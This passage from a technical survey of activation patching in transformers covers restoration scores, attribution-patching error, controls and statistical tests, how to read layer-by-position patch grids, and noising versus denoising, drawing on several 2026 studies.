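Studies in 2026 still differ on whether to use noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses Gaussian noise at the same strength, three standard deviations, and averages over ten draws. This makes the result depend less on any one draw, but it doesn't help if all ten put the model outside its normal range. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, avoids noise for the reason Zhang and Nanda gave. It replaces a component's output with one of three things: its average over the dataset, its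 average over prompts with other operators in place of the target, or its value when the closest related operator replaces the target. The two averages depend less on a single comparison, but they may be states that no prompt produces. Neither study measures how much the results of noise and swapped tokens would differ in a current model, which would require testing both on the same prompts.

### Windows of layers

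Zhang and Nanda also studied restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once, comparing each window's effect with the sum of the effects from patching its layers one at a time. With Meng and colleagues' original setup, which corrupts the prompt with noise and measures probability, the highest effect in the middle layers was 1.40 times the sum for three-layer windows, 1.75 times for five-layer windows and 1.59 times for ten-layer windows. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

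Patching a window of layers can have a larger effect than the sum of its single-layer patches for two reasons. When only one MLP is restored, its neighbours still compute from corrupted states, and their outputs may counteract the patch. Patching a window replaces those outputs too. Several layers may also jointly perform a step that none can complete alone. In either case, the result measures the effect of the whole window and does not show that the effect comes from its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

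Windows are less useful for the residual stream. A patch after layer 14 overwrites whatever earlier patches did at the same position. Compared with patching layer 14 alone, patching layers 10 to 14 together therefore adds only the effect that the patches at layers 10 to 13 have on other positions through attention.

### Small gaps between the runs

Restoration becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted margins are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. The second pair in this example has a gap of only 0.2:

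| Pair | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Gap | Change | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | -2.0 | +1.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The mean of the two ratios is 1.85, which suggests that the patch far overshot the clean margin. The ratio of the means, which divides the sum of the changes by the sum of the gaps, is 4.1 / 5.2 = 0.79. In bfloat16, with logits between 8 and 16, a gap of 0.2 is only about three rounding steps, so the ratio of 3.0 may be mostly numerical error.

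The ratio of the means is also an average of the individual scores, weighted by each pair's gap. In the example, pair 1 gets 96 per cent of the weight. This weighting keeps near-ties from distorting the grid, but a few pairs with very large gaps can dominate it. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel, so the researcher must ensure that "clean" means the same answer is favoured in every pair. The ratio of the means is the safer summary for most grids, but the spread of individual scores is still worth reporting, perhaps for pairs above a minimum gap fixed in advance.

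*Trust, but Don't Verify* handles the problem by winsorising, which replaces every score below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the score at that percentile. This keeps every condition and prevents a score of 50 from determining the average. However, the cut-offs are arbitrary, and scores just inside them may be inflated for the same reason as those outside.

Small gaps are rare in some experiments. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) averaged restoration over 200 pairs in a two-layer transformer that sorts elliptic curves, a type of mathematical equation, into two classes. The model is about 99 per cent accurate and each pair has one curve from each class, so the two margins nearly always have opposite signs. Konda's grid also shows that a cell can be informative without a high score. In the first layer, no input position restored more than 0.034 of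 the gap, because the model combines evidence from many positions. In the second layer, the effect was concentrated at the one position where the model's answer is read.

### Estimating the grid from gradients

Attribution patching estimates every cell without running a patched pass for each one. The gradient of the margin, $\nabla_h m$, gives the rate at which the margin changes as each number in the state $h$ changes. Multiplying it by the natural difference, the clean state minus the corrupted state, gives the estimate

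$$\hat{\Delta} = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_h m$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. Dividing by the gap between the margins turns it into an estimated restoration. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the states, and one backward pass supplies the gradients at all sites, so the 1,120 patched passes in the earlier example become three passes in all.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly between the corrupted state and the clean one. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes the estimate miss important components, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose an attention weight depends on a score through the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, as it does when only one position's score varies. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If a patch lowers the score to -1, the weight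 falls to 0.269, a change of 0.729. The gradient at 6 predicts a change of only 0.017, about 42 times too small.

The other is cancellation. A component may raise the margin by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recalculating the attention weights with the patched values and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They correct for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute estimates. They then rank the components and run real patches on the highest-ranked ones. The real patches remove false positives but can't recover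 a component that the ranking missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

A 2026 analysis locates the main source of error elsewhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\delta$ is the natural difference and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient itself changes. They found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, and little from the curve of the patched component's own activation function. In three families of models, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse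 than no correction.

Zhang and Wang also class Kramár and colleagues' correction as local, but it removed many false negatives in Pythia-12B. Both results can hold if local corrections work better for some types of component than for others. Kramár and colleagues corrected queries and keys, which feed directly into the attention calculation, where saturation can be severe. The test with local curvature used MLP neurons, whose outputs usually pass through much of the network before they affect the margin.

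Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. With an estimate of 1.0 and a second-order term of -0.6, the score is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 0.4. When the score is near 1, even the sign of the estimate is in doubt. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. For a patch grid, it is simpler to run the real patch, which takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, than to correct the estimate, which takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component.

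The reliability of gradient estimates can differ greatly between two models on the same task. Wulff and Cangelosi compared these estimates with the effects of real patches in their two robot models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. At four of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect of reversing a direction in the instruction was close to zero, while the true effect was strongly negative. These models output movements and the measure was a prediction error, so the figures don't carry over to a margin between two words, but they do show that a good match in one model is no evidence of a good match in another.

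Zhang and Wang note that benchmarks, including one by Mueller and colleagues, now compare methods for locating components, but that these comparisons don't generally establish when an individual estimate is numerically reliable. With a short prompt and only residual-stream cells, running real patches is practical, so there is little reason to approximate them. Gradients are most useful for heads, neurons and very long prompts, where one can use them to choose which real patches to run and also patch a random sample of the cells they rank low.

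### Controls

A bug in patching code usually produces a plausible heatmap rather than a crash, so the first controls are cells whose scores are known in advance. Patching a position before the first difference between the prompts must give 0, and so must copying a state onto itself. Patching the last position after the last layer must give 1. This third check is needed because code that never applies its patches would pass the other two.

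In the first version of Rana's paper, for example, the patching code reused saved computations that earlier patches had modified, so one cell's patch could affect the next cell's result. Rana reran all the experiments with a fresh pass for each patch and checked that a run with no patch reproduced the original probability exactly.

Rana also measured how much next-token probabilities changed when the same prompt was run in different batches in bfloat16. Across 250 prompts, the median difference was 0.003. For a tenth of the prompts it was more than 0.04, which is large enough to matter when measuring an effect of 0.10. The largest difference was 0.18.

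These checks establish that the code works. Whether an effect depends on what the copied state contains is a separate matter, since any large change to a state may disturb the model. You and colleagues therefore compared each patch with a random perturbation of equal norm, that is, the same length in a random direction. Their adjusted effect is

$$(m_{\text{patch}} - m_{0}) - (m_{\text{random}} - m_{0}')$$

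where $m_0$ and $m_0'$ are the unmodified margins from the same batches as the patch and the perturbation. If a patch raises the margin by 0.8 and a random change of the same size raises it by 0.3, the adjusted effect is 0.5.

A random vector is a fairly weak comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses, so a random change may have little effect even if many kinds of meaningful change would affect the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. For the Colosseum prompt, this could be a state from a prompt about a composer or a chemical element. If that moved the margin towards "Paris" as far as the Eiffel Tower state did, the original effect would have little to do with the landmark.

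Patching in both directions provides another check. You and colleagues copied states from, for example, a prompt with a consultation cost into one without, and then the reverse. They combined the two effects as

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{forward}} - \Delta_{\text{reverse}})$$

If copying in the cost moves the margin by +0.6 and removing it moves the margin by -0.4, T is 0.5. If every patch at that site moves the margin towards consulting by 0.5, both effects are +0.5 and T is zero.

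The model's architecture may also fix some cells at zero. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, one of the three models that You and colleagues patched, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers. As a result, no later computation uses the states at non-final positions from layer 23 onwards, and that part of the grid is blank whatever the task.

### Choosing sites and testing them

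The largest measured effect in a grid is partly due to chance. If none of 1,120 cells had any effect and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would still be expected to lie about 3.3 standard errors above zero. Neighbouring cells usually have related errors, which reduces the problem, but an effect measured on the same prompts used to select the cell will still tend to be too high.

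You and colleagues avoided this by choosing their sites on one set of questions and testing them on another. They scanned eight layers at the three role positions, using 128 questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test. They ranked the sites by the average size of T over three contrasts between prompts, and fixed one layer at the cost position and one at the response position for each model. At the response position, they excluded the last tenth of the model's depth, because patching there restores the clean output almost automatically. They tested the chosen sites on 512 science questions from ARC-Challenge.

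The test used two sets of prompts. The second had new wording, different expert accuracies, different costs and a 12-second delay instead of a 10-second one. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing on held-out families of prompts. Otherwise, a site may do well only because the selection and test prompts share a template.

Three models, two sites, three contrasts and two sets of prompts make 36 comparisons, and testing each in both directions makes 72 tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and no true effects, about 3.6 of the 72 would pass by chance. You et al. used the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by 72, the second by 71 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. For any test to pass, the smallest p-value therefore has to be below about 0.0007.

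They calculated the p-values with a sign-flip test. If a patch has no effect, a question's measured effect is as likely to be positive as negative. The test gives each question's effect a random sign, recomputes the mean, and repeats this 2,000 times to find how often chance alone gives a mean as large as the observed one. Under the usual counting rule, the lowest possible p-value with 2,000 repetitions is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, which is just small enough to survive the correction. With 1,000 repetitions, the minimum would be about 0.001, and even the strongest result would have failed the correction.

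A comparison counted as confirmed only if both directions passed, had the same sign as on the 128 selection questions, and had 95 per cent confidence intervals that excluded zero. Half of the 36 comparisons met this standard. The standard is demanding, so a site that fails it may still have a real effect that is small or works in only one direction.

The unit of analysis in these tests is the question. You and colleagues ran every question with two orderings of the answer labels and kept the two together in the analysis, because they are not independent evidence. The confidence intervals in Rana's first version wrongly treated 16 sampled answers to one prompt as if they came from 16 prompts. The corrected version resamples whole prompts. Likewise, a grid of 1,120 cells measured on 20 prompt pairs provides evidence from only 20 pairs.

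## Reading a grid for where the margin is set

Some of the highest scores in a patch grid, and many of the zeros, follow from the way a transformer works and would appear in the grid of any model. The first step in reading a grid is to set those cells aside, because the highest score may not show where the model makes its decision.

### Cells with known scores

In the simplest case, two prompts for a decoder-only transformer differ in one token, and each patch replaces the residual stream at one site. The architecture then fixes these cells:

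| Site | Restoration | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changed token, before the first layer | 1 | The patch turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one |
| All other positions, before the first layer | 0 | The tokens are the same in both prompts |
| Positions before the changed token, at every layer | 0 | They receive nothing from later positions, so their states are the same in both runs |
| Non-final positions, after the last layer | 0 | No later layer reads them |
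| Final position, after the last layer | 1 | The logits depend only on this state |

The fixed cells also constrain their neighbours. One layer before the end, a non-final state can affect the answer only through the last layer's attention at the final position. One layer after the start, the other positions have had only one layer in which to receive information from the changed token. These scores will usually be close to 0 or 1, though they don't have to be. So a score of 0.95 at the final position two layers before the output is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

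If the prompts differ in several tokens, patching any one of them at the input may restore only part of the gap, or none of it if the tokens matter only in combination. If only the final token differs, every cell in its column is 1 because all earlier positions are already the same in both runs, so the grid contains no information about layers.

Patching every position in a row at once must also give 1 at any depth, because the layers above then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. The grid shows how much of that effect patching a single position produces.

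### A worked grid

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Louvre is in", the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and each word is one token. As in the earlier example, the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is +3.0 in the clean run and -2.0 in the corrupted run. The scores below are invented, and the column for "The" is left out because it would contain only zeros.

| Depth | Landmark (changed token) | "is" (middle token) | "in" (final token) |
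|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early layers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Middle layers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Late layers | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After the last layer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The gap is 5.0, so each score converts into a margin. In the middle row, patching the landmark raises the margin from -2.0 to -0.5, patching "is" raises it to +1.0, and patching "in" to -1.5. Only the patch at "is" makes the model prefer "Paris".

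The high scores move from the landmark to "is" and then to "in" as you read down the table. In the early layers, the rest of the model still depends on the landmark's own position for the landmark's identity. By the middle layers, attention has copied much of that information to "is", so a patch at the landmark comes too late to have its full effect. By the late layers, nearly all of it has reached "in", and restoring the landmark's state has no effect.

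As with any patch to the residual stream, a high score means that the information is present by that layer, not that the layer computed it. For example, the top left cell scores 1.0 before any layer has run, when the state is just the initial vector for the word "Louvre". The 0.95 at "in" shows that the relevant information reached that position somewhere between the middle and late rows, but it doesn't show that a late layer worked out the answer.

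The scores in each row of this example add up to 1 for simplicity. In real grids they often don't, because two positions can hold copies of the same information, and patching either one alone may restore most of the gap or fail to.

### Movement and computation

The update equation for the residual stream shows more exactly what a change in score from one layer to the next can mean. Suppose a researcher patches the final position after layer $l-1$ and lets layer $l$ run. The new state is

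$$h^{(l)} = h_{\text{clean}}^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a$ and $m$ are again what attention and the MLP add. If attention adds the same vector as in the clean run, the MLP receives the same input as in the clean run and also produces the same output. The result is the clean state after layer $l$, which is exactly what a patch one layer later would have inserted, so the two cells have the same score. They can differ only if attention in layer $l$ brings in something different from the other positions, which still hold corrupted states.

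In the other columns, a score can also change because attention in layer $l$ carries information away to later positions. In every case, two neighbouring rows differ only if attention moves information between positions. An MLP that works on information already present at its own position does not create a difference between rows.

Two different models can therefore produce the same residual-stream grid. One might recall "Paris" at the landmark in layer 5 and move that answer to "in" at layer 20. Another might move the landmark's identity to "in" at layer 20 and recall "Paris" there in layer 25. In both grids, the landmark column is bright up to layer 20 and the "in" column is bright afterwards. Patching the outputs of individual MLPs may distinguish the two models.

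The grid also doesn't show anything that moves both margins equally. Suppose layer 25 adds 2.0 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" whatever the landmark is. Without that layer, the margins would be +1.0 and -4.0 instead of +3.0 and -2.0, but the gap would still be 5.0 and the restoration scores would be the same. The grid locates only the source of the difference between the two margins, so finding where the rest of the margin comes from requires another method.

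### A handover in numbers

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, report a handover layer by layer. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers a multiple-choice question about a text in one pass. Each option consists of a marker token followed by a name and a description, and the model computes one score for each marker. If the name and the description conflict, the model is supposed to follow the description.

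To make the corrupted prompts, Khan and his co-authors moved every name to the next option's description. For 320 questions, they copied states from the original prompt into the corrupted one and measured the margin of the correctly described option over its best competitor. The fine-tuned version of the model they examined most closely chose the correctly described option 90.3 per cent of the time with the original names and 26.6 per cent after the swap.

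Half of the questions came from two sets of options, departments and topics, that the researchers also used to select components for other experiments. The other half came from two held-out sets. Each patch replaced the states of all the markers, or of all the names, at one layer:

| Layer | Markers, selection sets | Markers, held-out sets | Names, selection sets | Names, held-out sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
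| 8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effect shifts from the names to the markers between about layers 13 and 19, with the largest change at layer 16. At that layer, the scores for the selection sets add up to 1.46, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

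Khan and colleagues also tested the route directly by blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name. Without blocking, the model picked the option with the right name and the wrong description on 66.9 per cent of the swapped questions. Blocking layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2 per cent and left accuracy with the original names almost unchanged, at 90.0 per cent. Blocking the same connections in the first eight layers changed the results by at most 0.6 percentage points. This method removes a path instead of replacing a state, so its agreement with the grid is good evidence that the information moves in layers 14 to 17. The result surprised the researchers, who had predicted in writing that this would happen in the first third of the network.

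Unlike in a decoder-only model, a position in Laya can differ between the runs even if it comes before every changed token, because attention runs in both directions. After the 28 layers of the main network, two more attention layers mix all the positions. The zeros for names at layer 24 would be unremarkable near the end of a decoder-only model, but they are informative in Laya because later layers could still have used the difference at the names and evidently didn't.

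A site can get a low score in the table even if it holds the relevant information. A probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90 per cent accuracy from layer 0 onwards, but patching the markers before layer 13 restored less than 0.05 of the gap. The patch had little effect because the markers took in the corrupted names again in later layers.

Patching the descriptions restored at most 0.05 at any layer, because the descriptions are the same in both prompts and there was little for a patch to restore. They still matter a good deal to the decision. When the researchers blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate at which the model chose the right description on the held-out sets fell from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent. An empty column therefore means only that the position carries no useful difference between these two prompts.

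The same handover can occur in models that decide differently. Another version of Laya, whose training data included names moved to the wrong descriptions, followed the name on only 11.2 per cent of swapped questions. Patching the markers still restored half of the gap by layer 13 on the selection sets and layer 16 on the held-out sets, close to the ordinary version's layer 16 on both. Blocking attention to the descriptions raised the share of questions on which the model followed the name to 55.9 per cent, so it was still using the names but giving the descriptions more weight. Restoration is measured as a fraction of each model's own gap, so it doesn't show how much the names matter in one version compared with the other.

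The questions were synthetic and short, averaging 101 tokens, and all the models were versions of Laya. Khan and colleagues could patch a name only if it had the same number of tokens as the one it replaced, which was true of 86 per cent of the options. This probably explains why patching markers, names and descriptions together restored only 0.86 to 0.95 of the gap before layer 16, whereas patching every position would have restored all of it.

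### Cost and wording in the help-seeking study

In their help-seeking study of decoder-only models, You and colleagues confirmed 18 of 36 patching comparisons in both directions. The effect of introducing a cost for consulting the expert appeared at the cost number and the response position in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The effect of describing the cost as a waiting time appeared at the response position in all three models, but not at the cost number.

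The prompts themselves partly explain why the size of a cost and its wording show effects at different positions. Introducing a cost changes the number, so a patch at that token should have a large effect in early layers. Rewording the cost leaves the number unchanged, so the state there can differ only if attention has brought in information from reworded text earlier in the prompt. If the reworded text comes later, the state can't differ at all. The absence of a wording effect at the number is therefore weak evidence that the models handle size and wording at different positions. The positive results at the response position are more informative, because the words there are the same in both prompts. They show that information about the wording had reached the end of the prompt by the chosen layer.

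Gemma-4-E4B-it, the third model, may lack the cost effect simply because the cost barely changed its behaviour, leaving little for a patch to transfer. When the cost rose from 0 to 0.1 points, the rate at which it asked for help fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The rate rose by 5.0 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.2 in SmolLM3-3B. However, a margin can move without changing many decisions.

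Under the scoring rules, the new penalty should have reduced Qwen3-4B's requests for help by 12.9 points, but requests rose. The patches located internal states that carry this effect, but they don't explain why the model responds to a penalty in the wrong direction.

Gemma also has the extra blank cells mentioned earlier. In a standard transformer, each layer computes its attention keys and values from the current states. Keys determine how much attention a position receives, and values are the information it passes on. Gemma's later layers use stored keys and values instead, as You and colleagues point out. As a result, the non-final columns in the two-prompt case are zero in 19 rows, from layer 23 onwards, rather than only in the last row.

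The final position can go on collecting information from earlier positions after layer 23, through the stored keys and values. A researcher who didn't know this might see every earlier column go dark by layer 23 and conclude that the model had learned to finish moving information to the final position there. If a patch at the final position after layer 30 restores 0.6 of the gap, the missing 0.4 is in the stored keys and values, which a residual-stream patch at layer 30 doesn't replace. Even patching every position at once would not restore the full margin, although it would in a standard transformer.

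### Whether late layers only pass on the decision

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) conclude in *For What Reason?* that the model's decision is complete once the final column reaches 1, and that the remaining layers add nothing to it. They studied sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where the right word is "able" and changing "so" to "yet" makes it "unable". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 32 layers, on a test set of 30 examples and measured the logit difference between the two words.

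The pair differs in one token, so the grid has the fixed cells described above. Patching at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early to middle layers. Patching the final token's block output changed it from about layer 15 onward. This block output appears to be the whole residual stream after a layer. Bhattacharyya and Wein infer that the early layers encode whether the relation is causal or contrasting, that the middle layers combine this with the rest of the sentence, and that "later layers merely transmit the decision".

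The grid shows the layer at which the handover occurs, but the interpretation goes further than the grid supports. A patch at "so" would change the answer even at the input, where the state holds only the word and nothing about how the clauses relate. Its effect must also disappear by the end of the network. The claim that late interventions are ineffective fits patches to attention outputs, which replace only what one layer adds. It can't hold for whole-state patches at the final token, because a patch there after the last layer must produce the other prompt's answer.

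From layer 15 onwards, the grid supports only the narrower claim that the final position has already received enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. Later MLPs might still turn a representation of "contrast" into a preference for "unable". Bhattacharyya and Wein found that patching MLP outputs had little effect, which counts against this, though several layers could make the conversion together without any one of them having a large effect.

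Another result suggests that late layers do more than pass on a decision. They measured how far each layer's attention output points towards one answer by taking its inner product with the difference between the two answers' output vectors. Layer 22 mostly pushed towards "able". If it does this for both prompts, it changes both margins by a similar amount and patching won't detect it, as with the layer in the earlier example that always favoured "Paris". This evidence is only suggestive, because the inner product doesn't account for what later layers do with that output.

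Skipping the late layers is a more direct test of whether they are needed. Khan and colleagues skipped the two additional layers at the end of Laya by passing each marker's state straight to the final scoring step, and accuracy with the original names fell only from 90.3 to 89.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the decision is already present before those two layers. The scores of 1.00 in the marker column don't show this, because they would have been the same if the last layers had done a great deal of work at the markers themselves.

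### An early null as a control

A score near zero can be as predictable as a score near one. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four models that accept speech as well as text. They used pairs of recordings in which the same or nearly the same words were spoken differently, such as a question and a statement, or a neutral and an angry voice, and the model had to name the type of speech. They copied the state at the answer position from one recording's run into the other's, at a late layer where that state best distinguished the two answers, and measured the change in log-odds.

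All 36 average shifts went in the predicted direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni, copying an angry state into a neutral run moved the log-odds towards "angry" by 3.37, and the reverse patch moved them by -3.38. As a control, Peng and Nuchged repeated the patch at layer 1 for two of the models. The shifts were about 0.00, with every confidence interval within 0.02 of zero. They conclude that the late-layer result is not a generic consequence of swapping hidden states.

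The layer-1 control can't establish this. The two prompts end with the same written question, so the states at the answer position are the same at the input. By layer 1, attention has had almost no chance to bring in information about the voice, so the patch replaces a state with a nearly identical one. The effect would be close to zero in most models even if late patches were disruptive. A better control would copy a late-layer state from a different recording with the same emotion. That state would differ in many ways but should not change the answer.

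The late patches provide better evidence than the control does, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to raise the log-odds by 3.37 when patching in one direction and lower them by almost as much in the other. But the location of the patch is less informative than it looks. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it was at layer 26 of the 28-layer language model, where the answer position must already carry most of what determines the output. The shift there should therefore be close to the difference between the two unpatched runs. Peng and Nuchged find large shifts in some models and small ones in others, which may largely reflect how differently each model answers the two recordings without patching. Dividing each shift by that difference, as restoration does, would show what fraction of it the patch reproduces.

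Peng and Nuchged also patched every position at the late layer, and the results were erratic. For questions and statements in Phi-4-multimodal, the shifts were +3.19 in one direction and +1.65 in the other, when the second should have been negative. They say this is to be expected when replacing many states, and count it as further evidence for the answer position. In aligned prompts, however, replacing every state at a layer reproduces the other run exactly, so the average shifts must be equal and opposite. More likely, the recordings had different lengths and the positions didn't line up. In that case, we can learn little from the comparison about where the information is.

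### Separating the question from the answer

A handover to the final position doesn't show what information has arrived there. For example, the original prompt could be "Ben, a baker, lives in Rome. Job:" and the clean prompt could end in "City:" instead. If copying the clean prompt's state at the final colon into the original prompt makes the model answer "Rome", that state might contain the answer itself, or only the request for a city, which later layers then use to find "Rome" in the text.

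Request-patching separates them by changing the text as well as the question. Suppose the copied state comes from "Anna, a chemist, lives in Paris. City:", and the run that receives it has the prompt about Ben and his job. There are three meaningful outcomes:

| Answer after the patch | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|
| "baker" | Nothing that changed the answer |
| "Rome" | The request for a city, which the model applied to Ben's text |
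| "Paris" | The answer from Anna's text |

The colon is the same in both prompts, so patching it at the input must leave the answer as "baker". Patching after the last layer must produce "Paris", because the model computes its answer from the patched state. "Rome" is the informative result, because neither unpatched run gives that answer. If patches at a range of layers produce "Rome", the final position already holds the request at those layers, but later layers still have to retrieve the answer from the text. The copied state starts to supply the retrieved answer at the layer where the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This design can therefore show two steps that an ordinary grid for the two questions about Ben would show as one rise.

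### Exchanging states between two versions of a model

The patches so far compare two prompts in one model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave the same prompt to two versions of a model to find out what further training had changed. The prompts asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. After post-training, the answers separated the two kinds of text less well. Their d′, which measures how well a judge distinguishes two classes regardless of bias towards one answer, fell by 0.34 on average.

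The developers of two of the models had released a version from each stage of training, and Laubrock traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. He then used two methods to locate the change inside the network. In model stitching, he joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. In activation patching, he copied states from one version into the other at one layer and at chosen positions, such as those of the text or the question after it.

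In this design, the prompt has no changed token and the two versions' weights may produce different states at any position, so no column has to be zero because of its position. Patching every position at a layer also doesn't have to restore the full difference, because the patch stitches together everything below that layer from one version and everything above it from the other. If fine-tuning had altered only the upper layers, such a patch from below them would transfer nothing.

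Stitching suggested that the change was in the early layers. Patching showed that from the middle of the network onwards, the states that transferred the change were at the positions after the text, not at the text itself. Before the middle, the text states contributed in one of the two models. These results are consistent if the fine-tuned weights alter processing in the early layers and the effects reach the question by the middle layers. A researcher who had only the patching results from the middle layers might well have concluded that the change was in those layers.

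Laubrock then asked the models whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Post-training improved the answers of several base models. Using stitching, he attributed the improvement to weights in the middle layers, later than for the authorship task. By the middle of the network, the improvement was again at the positions after the statement. At shallower layers, the states at the statement contributed in all four models in which he traced the effect, and strongly in one. Patching at the statement could therefore recover a large part of the improvement or almost none, depending on the model and the layer.

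## When several sites carry the same information

A denoising score of 0.9 means that the clean state at one site was nearly sufficient for the clean answer, because copying it into the corrupted run restored most of the gap. Noising tests whether the clean state was necessary. If copying one corrupted state into the clean run removes most of the gap, the model needed the clean state at that site to keep its answer. Both results hold only for the pair of prompts tested and the condition of the rest of the network, which is corrupted in denoising and clean in noising.

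### Either site or both

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why a site can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that two sites, A and B, carry all the relevant information, and that the margins are the same as before, +3.0 in the clean run and -2.0 in the corrupted run. One model outputs "Paris" if either site has a clean state, while another does so only if both sites do.

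| State at A | State at B | Margin if either is enough | Margin if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| clean | corrupted | +3.0 | -2.0 |
| corrupted | clean | +3.0 | -2.0 |
| corrupted | corrupted | -2.0 | -2.0 |

Denoising starts from the bottom row and makes one state clean. If either site is enough, the margin rises to +3.0 and each site scores 1. If both are necessary, the margin doesn't change and each scores 0. Noising starts from the top row and corrupts one state, so each site scores 0 if either is enough and 1 if both are necessary. A dark cell may therefore be a necessary site in a denoising grid, or a site with a working substitute in a noising grid.

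Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron is sufficient because its clean value already reflects the earlier computation. For the same reason, a high denoising score at a late site doesn't mean that earlier sites were unimportant.

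### The gap between the two tests

Most real components fall between these extremes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect of a component equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term:

$$I = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{denoised}} - m_{\text{noised}} + m_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In the table, I is -5 if either site alone is enough and +5 if both are necessary. It is zero when the component and the rest of the network contribute to the margin independently, and then both tests give the same result.

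They measured the term in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. One of the heads that copy the right name had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, +2.575, but a noising effect of only +0.294. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. Their output matters only if other heads are also active, and those heads receive little useful input when the prompt contains no repeated name.

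How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads by noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.919 when the names swapped roles, 0.509 with unrelated names, and 0.15 with unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium. A ranking can be incomplete even when the two methods agree closely. With swapped names, the top 26 heads by noising left out four from the known circuit, but with unrelated names they included all four.

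A negative interaction suggests that a component has a substitute, but it doesn't identify the substitute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at four heads with negative interactions that earlier work had listed as backups for the name-copying heads. If the two groups were interchangeable, noising the name-copying heads should have made the backups more important, but for three of the four, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Another listed backup had an interaction close to zero, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Finding which components can replace each other therefore requires patching several components at once.

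### Contrast and level

Researchers often report ablation results next to patching results as if both measured how much a component matters. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities, even in an idealised model with no interactions. The margin on input $x$ in this model is

$$m(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

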